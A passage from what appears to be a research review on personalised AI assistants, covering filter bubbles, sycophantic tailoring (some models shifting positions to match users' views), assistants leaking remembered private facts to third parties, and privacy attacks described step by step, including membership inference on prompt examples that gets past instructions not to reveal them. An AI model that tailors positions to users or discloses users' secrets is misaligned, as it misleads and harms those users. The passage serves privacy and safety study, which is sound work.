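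The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Wang and colleagues report a recall of 30.6 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 in their main results, but 62.5 per cent in a separate check with the same kinds of information and number of retrieved passages. In their statistical analysis of 800 answers, the profile accounts for a loss of only 5.5 percentage points and the memories for 2.5. They don't reconcile these figures. The measure also gives no credit for depth. An adviser who picks the five best of 16 options and explains how to start on each would score badly, though many people would prefer that adviser.

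Which options an answer leaves out may matter more than how many. On the question about side income, answers for people aged 22 or younger favoured online surveys and other small digital tasks. Answers for women favoured selling crafts, and answers for people in poor health tended to leave out consulting, although it could suit someone who can't do physical work. This is the stereotyping described in the earlier section, but it is harder to spot because the answer contains nothing objectionable. But the evidence for any single pattern is weak. Wang and colleagues compared 42 options for each trait, so up to about two per trait would pass the usual significance test by chance.

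Telling the models to consider first whether they needed the profile and memories recovered only some of the missing options. GPT-5.4 mini's recall rose from 39.1 to 45.4 per cent, still far below the 86.5 per cent it reached with the question alone. The same instruction worked much better at stopping irrelevant remarks about the user, so it is apparently easier to stop a model from mentioning someone's job than from choosing advice to fit it.

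### Whether readers notice

The ratings in the table suggest that readers may not notice the loss. Recall fell by half, but the average usefulness rating dropped only from 4.6 to 4.3. A plausible reason is that people can't easily notice that an option is missing if they haven't thought of it. However, the raters were judging answers meant for invented people, and someone who needed a second income might look harder for missing options.

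Sharma and colleagues provide better evidence, from people researching subjects they already had opinions about. In their first experiment, 115 Americans looked up universal health care, student debt or federal money for sanctuary cities (which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement) and then wrote a short essay. Some used an ordinary search engine and others used a chat system built on GPT-4. Both systems drew on the same balanced collection of documents, and neither had any information about the user.

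The researchers took the percentage of each person's queries that leaned towards their existing view and subtracted the percentage that leaned against it. The difference averaged 1.5 points with the search engine and 15 to 16 points with the chat system. Since people made only three or four queries each, the chat system's difference amounts to about half a query per person. It may arise because people express their opinions more when they type full sentences. Whatever the reason, the narrowing came from the readers, so it would remain if developers removed all personalisation.

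In the second experiment, the researchers built versions of the chat system that leaned towards or against the user's view. People's queries leaned towards their own view by 43 points when the system favoured that view, compared with 16 points when it was neutral. People recognised a system that leaned against them. But they rated the one that leaned their way as only slightly more favourable to their view than the neutral one (3.28 versus 3.05 on a five-point scale), and the difference was not significant. A personalised assistant would be most likely to lean towards the user's view, which is the direction people find harder to detect.

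### What readers come to believe

The effects on belief in these experiments were small. With neutral systems, people's opinions did not change significantly, and chat users' essays were no more one-sided than search engine users' essays. But when both groups then read two new articles, chat users rated their agreement with the article on their own side about 1.8 points higher than with the opposing one on a five-point scale, compared with a gap of 0.8 points for search engine users. Chat users may therefore have become less receptive to the other side.

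The system that favoured the user's existing view moved opinions a further 0.27 points towards that view on a six-point scale, while the neutral system did not move them. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The comparison is also weakened by the neutral group having been recruited separately, for the first experiment. Sharma and colleagues deliberately created the slant by restricting the documents and instructing the model to take a side. A user profile may produce a much weaker slant.

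Other experiments confirm that conversations with language models can change minds, but not that they drive people apart. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports 4,088 conversations that shifted people's views on a broad range of topics. Unlike organised discussions among citizens, these conversations did not measurably reduce the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but this does not show that they widened it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, described in the previous section, people with opposite leanings moved closer together after talking to a somewhat sycophantic chatbot.

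An experiment like the one on X could test directly whether personalised assistants narrow people's beliefs. Researchers would give some people an assistant that remembers them and others one that doesn't, then compare what the two groups know and believe after several months. Until someone does this, the studies of outputs show only that this narrowing could happen.

### Getting out of a bubble

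A bubble does less harm if people can leave it easily. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, tried to measure this for systems that recommend films and books. They did not test written answers or real people. A language model played 200 users based on real viewing or reading histories, first with instructions to explore beyond their tastes and then with instructions to rely on the recommendations. Over eight rounds, each system kept learning from what the simulated users chose. The researchers defined

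escape potential = variety recommended to explorers / variety recommended to reliant users,

where variety is the number of different categories in a user's recommendations. A higher ratio means that making an effort changes more of what a user sees. The systems that predicted users' choices most accurately tended to have the lowest ratios. On films, one of the most accurate scored 1.24, while purely random recommendations scored 1.35. Feng and colleagues conclude that accuracy and escape pull against each other. They also found that replacing up to 30 per cent of the recommendations with random ones lowered the ratio slightly, and they infer that mild randomness doesn't help.

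Both conclusions depend heavily on using a ratio as the measure. Suppose explorers see 12 categories and reliant users see eight, which gives a ratio of 1.5. If random items add three new categories for everybody, the ratio falls to 15/11, or about 1.36, and the bubble appears to have got worse although everyone now sees more. A system that showed every category to every user would get the worst possible score, 1. The score for random recommendations is also strange, because those recommendations don't depend on what users do, so exploring can't make them more varied. The explorers were told to be more active and so looked at more pages, which probably explains the score. The study is therefore weak evidence even about film recommendations.

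Its underlying idea, to examine what happens when a person tries to see more, is still useful for assistants. Someone using an assistant can get outside their usual content more easily than someone scrolling through films. They can ask for the strongest case against their view, or open a temporary chat that doesn't use their profile. But people have to think of doing so, and in Sharma and colleagues' first experiment only about one query in 20 leaned against the user's own opinion.

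### Uniformity as the alternative

Defenders of personalisation reply that an unpersonalised assistant also narrows thought by giving everyone the same answer. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) points out that models asked what a wedding looks like tend to describe a Western one. If millions of people ask the same model for a wedding plan, a business idea or an interpretation of a poem, they may all get much the same answer.

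Language models' outputs are very uniform. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended questions. They first compared the answers' embeddings, which reflect what each text is about. On a scale where 0 means identical, two answers to the same question were on average 0.10 apart if they came from the same model and 0.18 apart if they came from different models. Randomly paired answers, mostly to different questions, were 0.90 apart.

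Part of this closeness is unavoidable because the answers share a topic, such as weddings. Qiu and colleagues therefore also matched the answers sentence by sentence, a method that agreed better with people's judgements of whether two texts meant the same. By this measure, the distances were 0.26 between answers from the same model, 0.32 between answers from different models and 0.56 for random pairs. The models still made similar points, but they differed more in wording, layout and how they opened and closed their answers.

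Qiu and colleagues compared models released from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures. Among the measures that changed significantly, answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of 22, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. Using several models may therefore offer slightly more variety than it used to, but people who all rely on the same model get more repetition. Earlier work that used embeddings alone had instead reported that models were becoming more alike over time.

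The reply is right that a single model for everyone is not a neutral starting point. But this evidence, like the evidence for filter bubbles, covers only what models write, not what people think after reading it. Personalisation also would not necessarily restore the kind of variety people need, because a system can increase variety within one person's reading while reducing it across a population, or the reverse.

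In the earlier example of 20 useful options, an unpersonalised model might give everyone the same 16, so nobody hears about the other four. A personalised model might give each person a different eight, so that somebody knows about each of the 20. The 16 are better for a person who decides alone, but the different eights may be better for a group whose members talk to each other, since they can pool what they know. The group gains little, though, if the options follow stereotypes and all the young people hear about online surveys, because each type of person then gets a standard answer.

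### Explaining the same facts or choosing different ones

An assistant could adapt its answers to the two neighbours without creating a bubble by telling both of them all four results and adapting only the explanation. For the parent, it might explain what a fall of a fifth in pollution means for a child with asthma. For the shopkeeper, it might compare the 6 per cent fall in takings with the usual difference between a good month and a bad one. Both would learn the same facts, and would probably understand them better than from a standard summary.

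Even then, an explanation can be slanted. The four-minute delay is about the length of a song, and it adds up to more than half an hour a week for someone who drives to work and back. Both comparisons are accurate, but an assistant that always gives the parent the song and the shopkeeper the weekly total is siding with each reader. Asking both neighbours afterwards what happened to pollution, collisions, journey times and takings would show whether either had missed a fact, but not whether their explanations differed in emphasis.

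Choosing different facts for different people can be reasonable. If the shopkeeper asks whether to change her delivery times, she needs the figures on traffic but not those on asthma. If she asks what the trial showed because she is about to vote on it, she needs both, since her vote will also affect the air her neighbour's son breathes. Which facts can be left out depends on why the user is asking, and the user's profile alone doesn't reveal that.

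Some assistants already adapt their answers to the user's opinions on certain subjects but not on others. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations in which users revealed an opinion in small talk, asked a related question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 took a position in 93 per cent of its answers, and that position differed by about three points on a scale from 0 to 10 between strongly conservative and strongly liberal users. Gemma 4 took no position with any user. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position for every user. The exception was Grok 4.3, whose answers shifted most for users who doubted climate science.

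These scores measure which side an answer took, so they would miss the narrowing that affects the two neighbours. An assistant could decline to tell either of them how to vote and still give each a different half of the council's findings. If the shopkeeper's answer has to be short, the assistant can at least say that it covers only trade and traffic and that the council also measured pollution and collisions, so the shopkeeper knows what else to ask about.

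## Privacy of the person whom the assistant remembers

The shopkeeper's assistant can favour her side of an argument only because it has a record of her occupation. Her occupation is public, but a user profile can also contain secrets. Suppose a man has seen a counsellor about his gambling every Thursday evening since January. His wife and doctor know, but his employer, a bank, doesn't. His assistant can read his calendar, email and a year of conversations, and it writes to other people on his behalf.

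### Secrecy, control and context

Most people would call it a breach of privacy if the man's manager learned about the counselling, but not if a specialist treating him did. Privacy sometimes means secrecy, and in that sense he loses some privacy in both cases, because someone new learns about it.

Privacy can also mean control. In 1967 the legal scholar Alan Westin defined it as people's claim to decide when, how and to what extent information about them reaches others. On this view the man keeps his privacy if he agreed to a disclosure, even by accepting a page of settings he never read. But if his doctor discusses his file with a colleague in the same practice without asking him, he loses privacy, even though he would probably expect such a discussion.

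In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different account, contextual integrity, in which a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting. According to *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), those norms concern the actors, the type of information and the "transmission principles", meaning the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence. Information about the man's gambling may go to his doctor in confidence, but it doesn't belong in an email to his manager about holiday dates.

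Much of the research on assistants uses this account, because an assistant that shared nothing would be useless. However, the account needs settled norms, like those between patients and doctors, and people disagree about whether an assistant is more like a confidant, a secretary or a search engine.

### Four channels

Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026), in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, distinguish four channels through which a personalised system can compromise someone's privacy. The man's assistant could use all of them:

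- Access to data beyond the task. He asks for a restaurant near his office, and the assistant searches his email and copies a letter from the counsellor into its prompt. The answer needn't mention the letter for this to count.
- Inference. He has never mentioned gambling, but he has asked about consolidating loans and blocking betting sites, and the system works it out.
- Exposure through behaviour. A colleague who is planning a night out writes to the assistant, which turns down the casino and every Thursday.
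- Combination over time. One conversation contains an appointment time, another a room number and a third the name of the building. Together they identify the counselling service.

Inference needs the most care, because personalisation depends on it. Salha-Galvan and Xu don't count inference as a privacy violation in itself. It becomes a problem when the system infers something sensitive that the task doesn't require or the user wouldn't expect, and a worse one if the system keeps the result or uses it elsewhere.

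The channels overlap, and a system can leak private information even if each part passes its own privacy test. For example, differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee to the people whose data was used to build a model, but it doesn't cover a letter included in the prompt.

### What ChatGPT wrote down

The best evidence about what an assistant keeps comes from Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who used their right under EU data protection law to get a copy of their data and donated it to the study. Files from 65 of them contained 2,050 saved memories in total.

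ChatGPT created 96 per cent of the entries without being asked to. The researchers searched the message that triggered each entry for words such as "remember" or "store" and found an explicit request in only 84 cases. Users may still have welcomed many of the other entries.

About 28 per cent of the entries contained personal data as EU law defines them, such as names or details of someone's finances. Seven per cent contained data in categories that the law protects more strictly, most often about health, and 54 per cent of participants had at least one such entry. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the entries, and its labels matched the researchers' only 74 per cent of the time on average.

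Psychological insights appeared in 52 per cent of entries. This category was broader than its name suggests. It included some entries about feelings, such as one recording that the user "has been feeling lonely at times", but it also covered wishes, preferences and goals, which appeared in 73 per cent of the psychological entries. One entry was included for recording that a user had not known what a Gantt chart was.

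The researchers describe 84 per cent of memories as grounded in what the user said. This figure is based on how much of an entry's wording also appears in the user's history, including earlier memories. In a stricter check, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from that history. It rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logical inferences and 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Accuracy also has a drawback for privacy, since a correct note about someone's health exposes more than a mistaken one.

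The study covered the older system, which kept a list of separate notes. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* (2026), OpenAI began on 4 June 2026 to introduce the rebuilt version described in the first section, which continually updates what it remembers from the whole chat history. Users now see a summary, which OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns can leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for it or derived from sources it doesn't list individually. Users can go back to the list where that option exists.

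The study's percentages therefore don't describe ChatGPT today, but they may understate how much personal information the new system can use. In the conversations that produced the memories, the old system saved nothing from about 21,000 messages, although GPT-4o found personal details in roughly 60 per cent of them. The new system can use these messages.

How much a system infers also depends on the model. In a pilot described in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), models kept a profile of two invented people over eight rounds of conversation, starting from three facts. GPT-5.5's profile grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125, while the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano's stayed at about 15. The instruction to retain existing entries encouraged growth, so the difference between models matters more than the totals.

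### Telling the wrong person

A remembered fact does little harm while only the person it describes sees the result, but the risk grows when the assistant writes to someone else. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten invented people, each with about 147 remembered facts and 45 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or a financial adviser. A fact could be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another. For example, a man's high blood pressure belongs in a message to his doctor but not in one about his investments.

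The researchers decided which facts belonged where by having GPT-5 answer as three kinds of people, from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned, and keeping only the labels all three agreed on. This excludes cases where norms are disputed, but it also means GPT-5 was tested against labels based on its own judgement, which probably helped its score.

The main measure is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once where they didn't belong, over all the tasks and five attempts at each. This differs from the share of messages that leak. If a fact has probability p of slipping into any one message, the chance that it has slipped out after n messages is

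1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1 per cent, that comes to 33 per cent after 40 messages. GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1 per cent after one task to 9.6 per cent after 40, and to 25.1 per cent when it attempted each task five times.

| Model | Facts revealed where they didn't belong | Necessary facts shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
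| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The trade-off that Mireshghallah and colleagues see between discretion and usefulness isn't fixed. GPT-4o's results fit it, but GPT-5 shared about as many necessary facts as Qwen3 while committing little more than a third as many violations. The models usually recognised which area of life a task concerned but then failed to choose among the details within it. Telling them to be careful made them share either nearly everything or nearly nothing.

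These models date from 2025 or earlier, and later work suggests that training matters a great deal. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a training method that kept a small model's rate on this test below 5 per cent after 48 tasks, compared with about 26 per cent without it. Other training makes the problem worse. In *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a model further trained for helpfulness mentioned an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *BenchPreS* similarly found that the models that follow a user's preferences most closely are also more likely to apply those preferences inappropriately in messages to third parties.

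While the tasks in CIMemories were ordinary errands, *PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when someone seeks a secret. It used four small generated communities, totalling 48 people, with messages, purchases and chats with an AI. Each secret came with a list of the people entitled to know it. An assistant that could search one person's records then held conversations of up to ten rounds on that person's behalf with another model, which played someone who wanted the secret.

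On average, the five assistants revealed the whole secret to someone not entitled to it in 15.8 per cent of conversations. Indirect hints worked almost as well as direct questions. Instructing the assistants to protect secrets cut the rate to 5.1 per cent, and they also became less likely to withhold secrets from people entitled to them. However, one model, Kimi K2, leaked more under direct questioning with the instruction than without it.

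With or without the instruction, the search step fetched a document containing the secret in about 62 per cent of turns when the other party had no right to it. In those turns, the secret stayed private only if the model left it out of its reply. In the man's case, a letter from the counsellor could be in the prompt whenever his manager writes.

Neither benchmark shows how often real assistants reveal real users' private information, because the people in both are invented. PrivacyBench also used a determined questioner, which could raise its leak rate, but it counted only complete disclosures, so it would miss a broad hint to the manager.

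### Facts that no single conversation contains

Checking each note separately for sensitive content doesn't prevent harmless notes from revealing something sensitive when combined. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another. Later the user comes across a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, the three conversations reveal the counselling appointment, which none of them reveals alone.

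The researchers built 288 such cases and gave the conversations to six memory systems one at a time. A small model then used what each system had retrieved to complete an ordinary task, such as writing a message about changing a date. The task didn't require the sensitive fact, and the model was told not to volunteer private information. It still stated the complete fact in 5.9 to 13.9 per cent of cases, depending on the memory system. When its prompt contained the full conversations instead, the rate was 22.9 per cent.

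LangMem had the lowest disclosure rate, mostly because its memory was worse. The necessary details reached the model only 60 per cent of the time, and when they did, it disclosed the fact about as often as with the leakiest systems. The model also completed its task in at most a fifth of the cases, so the rates may not carry over to leading assistants. A better model would not remove the underlying problem, because when a system saves the booking code, the directory entry that makes it sensitive may not yet be in the record, so neither the user nor the system can recognise the risk.

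### Choices that give the user away

An agent can reveal information from a user's profile without stating it. If it repeatedly books vegetarian restaurants for someone, the people it deals with can guess that person's diet.

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an outsider can learn about a user's hidden profile from the agent's behaviour. The outsider deals with the agent legitimately, as a supplier or collaborator would, and has no access to the account or the stored data. From the agent's choices over a series of ordinary requests, the paper's method recovered much of the profile. It scored 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards correct statements about the user and penalises wrong or missing ones. The best existing method scored 0.10.

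They also tried it on three commercial memory services, using invented users and 20 facts per service that they had confirmed were stored. The average score was 0.50, compared with 0.18 for the best alternative. The sample is small, and the score measures what an outsider can learn about facts a service has kept, not how much a typical agent reveals.

Two defences that screen each response before the agent sends it helped only partly. After 16 further requests, the method still recovered about 65 per cent as much against one defence as it did with no defence, and about 90 per cent as much against the other. Each response looked harmless on its own, but the evidence built up across responses.

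A stricter defence compares each choice with the one the agent would have made without the profile, and holds back choices that reveal too much. It lowered the average score to 0.19, but agents using it scored only 0.48 on a multiple-choice test of personalised answers, compared with 0.66 and 0.68 under the two lighter defences. On two of the three other tests, one of the lighter defences reduced performance the most. No setting of the strict defence both stopped the leak and kept the agent as useful as it had been. The leak is hard to prevent because the choices that expose the user are often the ones that make the agent useful.

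### Trackers on the page

Users' information can also reach other companies through the chatbot's website, whether or not the assistant personalises its answers. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) audited 42 chatbot sites in May 2026, 25 of them general and 17 for education, health or legal questions. On 21 sites, conversation titles reached outside advertising or analytics companies, and on nine, the user's exact words did.

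Much of this appears to be accidental. Many websites carry scripts that report the title of the page a visitor is on, such as "Men's Running Shoes" on a shop's site. A chatbot site typically gives each conversation its own page and generates a title from the user's question. The same script therefore reports a summary of what the user asked, which in the man's case could be "Telling my employer about gambling".

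Of the 21 sites, 19 also sent the user's email address to an outside company. On 15 of them, the same company received both the address and the conversation's title or text, so it could link the conversation to the user. Some health sites passed on messages about anxiety word for word.

This is stronger evidence than the benchmarks, because the researchers recorded what live services sent. They tested from the eastern United States and agreed to tracking whenever asked, so people who live elsewhere or refuse may be tracked less. ChatGPT and Grok were among the 21, but both have since removed the trackers. Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot were not among them, though the audit didn't count data that a chatbot sends to the company that runs it.

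### Consent and deletion

Companies can reply that people choose what to tell an assistant and can see and delete what it remembers. This is partly right, because a user who turns memory off, or opens a temporary chat without personalisation, prevents most of the problems above except the trackers. If privacy means control over one's information, these settings do a lot to protect it.

But the reply depends on people knowing what they are agreeing to. Even if the man agreed to let his assistant read his calendar, he didn't thereby agree to let it work out why he is busy on Thursdays, and he couldn't have foreseen which of his remarks would become revealing in combination. Visitors to the audited sites couldn't learn what was happening from the privacy policies either. Bekos and colleagues found that the policies described the collection of page views and clicks but didn't mention that, on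 a chatbot, such data can include the substance of a conversation. Several policies stated that the company did not sell or share user data for targeted advertising while advertising and analytics scripts were collecting it.

Deleting what an assistant remembers takes more work than it appears to. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes the assistant less likely to bring a subject up but deletes nothing. To remove a saved memory completely, a user has to delete the memory, the chat it came from, and the same information in any other chats, files and connected apps. Disconnecting an app doesn't delete past conversations that used its contents. Turning memory off doesn't delete old chats, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns it on again. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

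*Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) points out that, in agents generally, the same information may survive in summaries, embeddings and temporary copies after the original record is deleted. Deletion also cannot undo the disclosure if the manager has already read the email.

Users can protect their privacy to some extent by asking questions without mentioning themselves. Dash and colleagues trained open models to suggest such rewordings, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies for quitting. More than 94 per cent of the reworded messages no longer tied the sensitive information to the user. But the assistant then can't take the user's circumstances into account, and someone trying to quit may be asking for advice that does.

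The man has a similar problem. He could turn memory off, but then he would have to explain his situation each time he wanted help with it. If he left it on, the assistant would have the information when it answered his manager as well as when it helped him prepare to see his doctor. He would want to choose who the assistant may share the information with, and a general memory switch doesn't let him do that.

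## Privacy of the people whose data are used to predict others

A man who hides his gambling can turn off his assistant's memory, but this doesn't affect ratings and conversations that have already helped a company learn what other people want. A system could also still infer things about him from people who resemble him.

Leaking the data of people a system learned from is a separate problem from using those data to infer things about others. Suppose 5,000 people with Parkinson's disease let a company learn from their conversations with its assistant. One of them, Ana, has told nobody else about her diagnosis except her doctor. If a stranger can discover from the assistant's answers that Ana's conversations are among the 5,000, her data have leaked. The company also learns from the 5,000 that people with the disease often ask why their handwriting has shrunk, why they sleep badly and why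 they can't smell their food. A bus driver who has never shared his data asks all three questions, and the system infers that he may have Parkinson's. This doesn't leak anyone's conversations, but the driver never disclosed that he had the disease and may not know it himself.

Information about a person is leaked, rather than predicted, if deleting that person's own records from the data about other users would have kept it hidden. Without Ana's records, nobody could discover that she was among the 5,000. The prediction about the driver would stay the same, because his records were never there.

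### How lists of related books exposed readers

On LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books, each book's page lists other books that its owners have. These lists combine many people's choices without naming anyone, but *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) showed that an outsider could use changes in the lists to work out which books a particular person had added.

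Suppose Ana has publicly reviewed a guide to lighthouses, a history of whaling and a manual on repairing accordions. She then adds a book about living with Parkinson's to her catalogue and keeps that entry private. The site now counts one more person who owns both the new book and each of the other three, so the new book becomes slightly more closely related to all of them. An attacker can exploit this in four steps:

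1. Collect items that the target has mentioned in public.
2. Save the related-items lists for those items at regular intervals.
3. Look for another item that enters or climbs several of the lists at about the same time.
4. If it moves in enough of them, conclude that the target has added it.

Obscure items reveal the most about their owners, because one person can visibly change the list for a manual on accordions, while thousands of people affect the list for a bestseller. Few people own all three of Ana's books, so the combination can help identify her.

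Calandrino and colleagues followed three very active LibraryThing users for four months, starting with 200 books from each person's collection. With strict settings, the attack made six inferences per user and 90 per cent were correct, while with loose settings it made 58 and half were correct. On Hunch, a site that asked people personal questions to improve its recommendations, the attack recovered a third of the secret answers of five volunteers and made no mistakes.

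The evidence from Amazon is weaker because the researchers could not see customers' purchases and could confirm an inference only if the customer later reviewed the item. In one case, a film with a gay theme entered the lists for five items that a customer had reviewed, and he reviewed the film within a month. The researchers also simulated a shop using real film ratings from 10,000 Netflix users. Among users with at least 100 public ratings, the attack identified 4.5 per cent of new ratings at 90 per cent accuracy. The attack therefore missed most activity, but a single correct inference can do harm if it concerns an illness.

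The attack revealed more than what people like the target tend to choose. On simulated Hunch users, it got about 74 per cent of answers right, compared with 34 per cent for a method that predicted them from the same statistics. It also worked better when nobody else resembled the target and failed when the target was not in the data, as one would expect of a leak.

### Telling whose data a language model has used

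Membership inference means working out from a system's behaviour whether a given person's data helped to build it. If everyone in a dataset has the same disease, an attacker who learns that someone is in it learns that person's diagnosis without reading the data. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, distinguish between personal data used to train a language model and personal data the system copies into the prompt when it answers.

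The strongest results for training data come from Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Model-Based Recommendation Systems*. They trained language models to recommend music, films, books and web bookmarks, then built a second model to imitate each one. They trained the imitation differently on records they knew were in the original model's training data and on records they knew were not, to exaggerate any difference in its responses to the two groups. A classifier then used measures such as the imitation's confidence to predict whether other records had been in the original's training data.

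The researchers measured how often the attack gave a higher membership score to a record from the training data than to one from outside it. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. With the model T5, the attack achieved 94 per cent for books, 90 for films, 68 for bookmarks and 67 for music. A standard attack, which also uses an imitation of the model but trains it the same way on all records, achieved between 52 and 68 per cent. However, the attacker already had 5 per cent of the training records and used the model's numerical outputs, which people don't see in an ordinary chat window.

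Attacks on the prompt need less access. In *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied systems whose hidden prompt contains the histories of one to ten other users, each with the recommendations that followed. The attacker knows the target's history and past recommendations and wants to find out whether they are in the prompt.

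In one attack, the attacker submits the target's history as if it were their own and asks for ten recommendations. If many match the target's old recommendations, the model has probably copied them from the prompt. The best cut-offs were between about six and ten matches. In the other attack, the attacker first replaces part of the history with unrelated items. A model with the original history in its prompt tends to repeat the old recommendations, while a model without it changes its recommendations to reflect the new items.

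Both attacks worked well on Llama 4, Mistral and GPT-OSS 120B. Telling the model not to reveal its examples stopped direct questions from working, but it often failed against the two attacks because they look like ordinary requests. The models' earlier training doesn't explain the attacks' success. When three of the models were given all but the last item of a film viewer's history, they correctly supplied that item for at most 0.22 per cent of users.

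These tests were easier than a real attack in one respect, because half of the targets were in the prompt. Suppose a system picks ten users at random from 10,000. An attack that identifies all ten but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would produce ten correct alarms and about 100 false ones. The protection from random selection disappears if the system instead selects users who resemble the person asking, because an attacker can then imitate Ana to make it more likely that her record is in the prompt.

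The survey by He and colleagues notes that two people with similar tastes may get similar recommendations even if the system learned from only one of them. An attack that looks for this similarity can therefore also err by mistaking a good prediction for a leak.

### Which peer-based designs are most exposed

None of these experiments shows that a deployed assistant has leaked the data it uses to predict other people's preferences. Calandrino and colleagues attacked live websites, but those were recommender systems that predate chat assistants. The tests on language models used open models and public datasets. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) cites other attacks that made language models reproduce their training text. One of these attacks worked on ChatGPT in 2023, but the text that the researchers could trace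 came from the web, not from other users' ratings.

The design that copies similar users' requests and favourite answers into the prompt probably poses the greatest privacy risk of those described earlier. An attacker could imitate Ana's known tastes so that the system selects her as a similar user, then ask about trembling hands so that it retrieves what she wrote about them. The model might then repeat details from her request.

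Calandrino and colleagues describe a related attack on recommenders that find a user's nearest neighbours. If the system uses the 20 most similar users, the attacker creates 20 fake accounts and gives each about eight items that the target is known to have. Each fake account's neighbours are then the other 19 fake accounts and, most likely, the target. Any recommended item that the attacker did not enter must have come from the target. The attack works only if the system treats new accounts as possible neighbours, so using a fixed database of past users would prevent it.

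An attacker could learn a person's preferences through CoPL, the system that blends peers P and Q, even though it doesn't give a newcomer any of their text. If the attacker copied P's known choices, CoPL could give P most of the weight, and the answers it favoured would then reveal P's other preferences. P-DPO trains the language model itself on people's rated answers, so the model might memorise some of them. LoRe is probably the least exposed, because a newcomer uses only scoring functions fitted to everyone's choices together. This ranking is based on the systems' designs, because the researchers above attacked other systems.

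Storing records as embeddings instead of words offers little protection if someone obtains the embeddings. In *Encoded but Exposed*, Beková and Alves (2026) compared stored embeddings of films with embeddings of public titles or descriptions. They ranked the candidate films for each stored embedding and scored the result as one divided by the correct film's rank, so first place scores 1 and second place scores 0.5. With 5,000 films and one popular embedding model, the average score was 0.99 when the stored text included the title and the attacker had only titles. It was 0.71 when the stored text and the attacker's text were only descriptions, taken from different sources. Removing names and other identifying details from the stored text lowered the 0.71 score to 0.33 but also made the recommendations worse.

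### A limit on what one person's data can change

Differential privacy guarantees that nobody can learn much from a system about whether it used a particular person's data. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, define the version that covers everything one user has contributed. Take any two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one user's contributions. A training procedure M, which includes some randomness, is private at the user level if for every set of possible results O

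Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The term δ allows for a small chance that the limit fails, and the experiments below set it at 1 in 100,000.

If ε is 1 and δ is 0, Ana's data can make any result at most e (about 2.72) times as likely. If training without her data has a 10 per cent chance of producing a model that recommends a certain clinic, adding her data can raise that chance to at most about 27 per cent. It can't lower the chance below about 3.7 per cent, because the inequality applies in both directions.

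The same limit applies to membership inference. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the company used Ana's data, no evidence from the model can make them more than 73 per cent sure. If they start at 1 per cent, the evidence can raise that to at most 2.7 per cent. The table shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as ε grows.

| ε | One person can multiply a result's probability by up to | Highest certainty for an attacker who starts at 50% |
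|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

These are upper limits that hold against any attack, so a real attacker may learn much less. But at ε = 8 the guarantee alone provides little assurance of privacy.

The protection also depends on whether ε covers a person or a single record. If Ana made 50 choices and ε is 1 for each, the limit for all 50 together is much weaker, at ε = 50. One way to strengthen it is to flip some of her choices at random before training. To keep ε at 1 for the whole person, this method can record each of her 50 choices correctly only 50.5 per cent of the time, which makes them almost useless. With one choice per person, it could record 73 per cent correctly.

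### What private preference training costs

Zhang and colleagues add the noise during training instead. At each step, their program averages the changes that each user's choices would make to the preference model. It leaves out users whose average differs too much from most of the others, because the remaining averages then need less noise to hide any one person. It then combines those averages and adds random noise. Leaving users out may make private training worse for people with unusual tastes, whom pooled preferences already serve badly.

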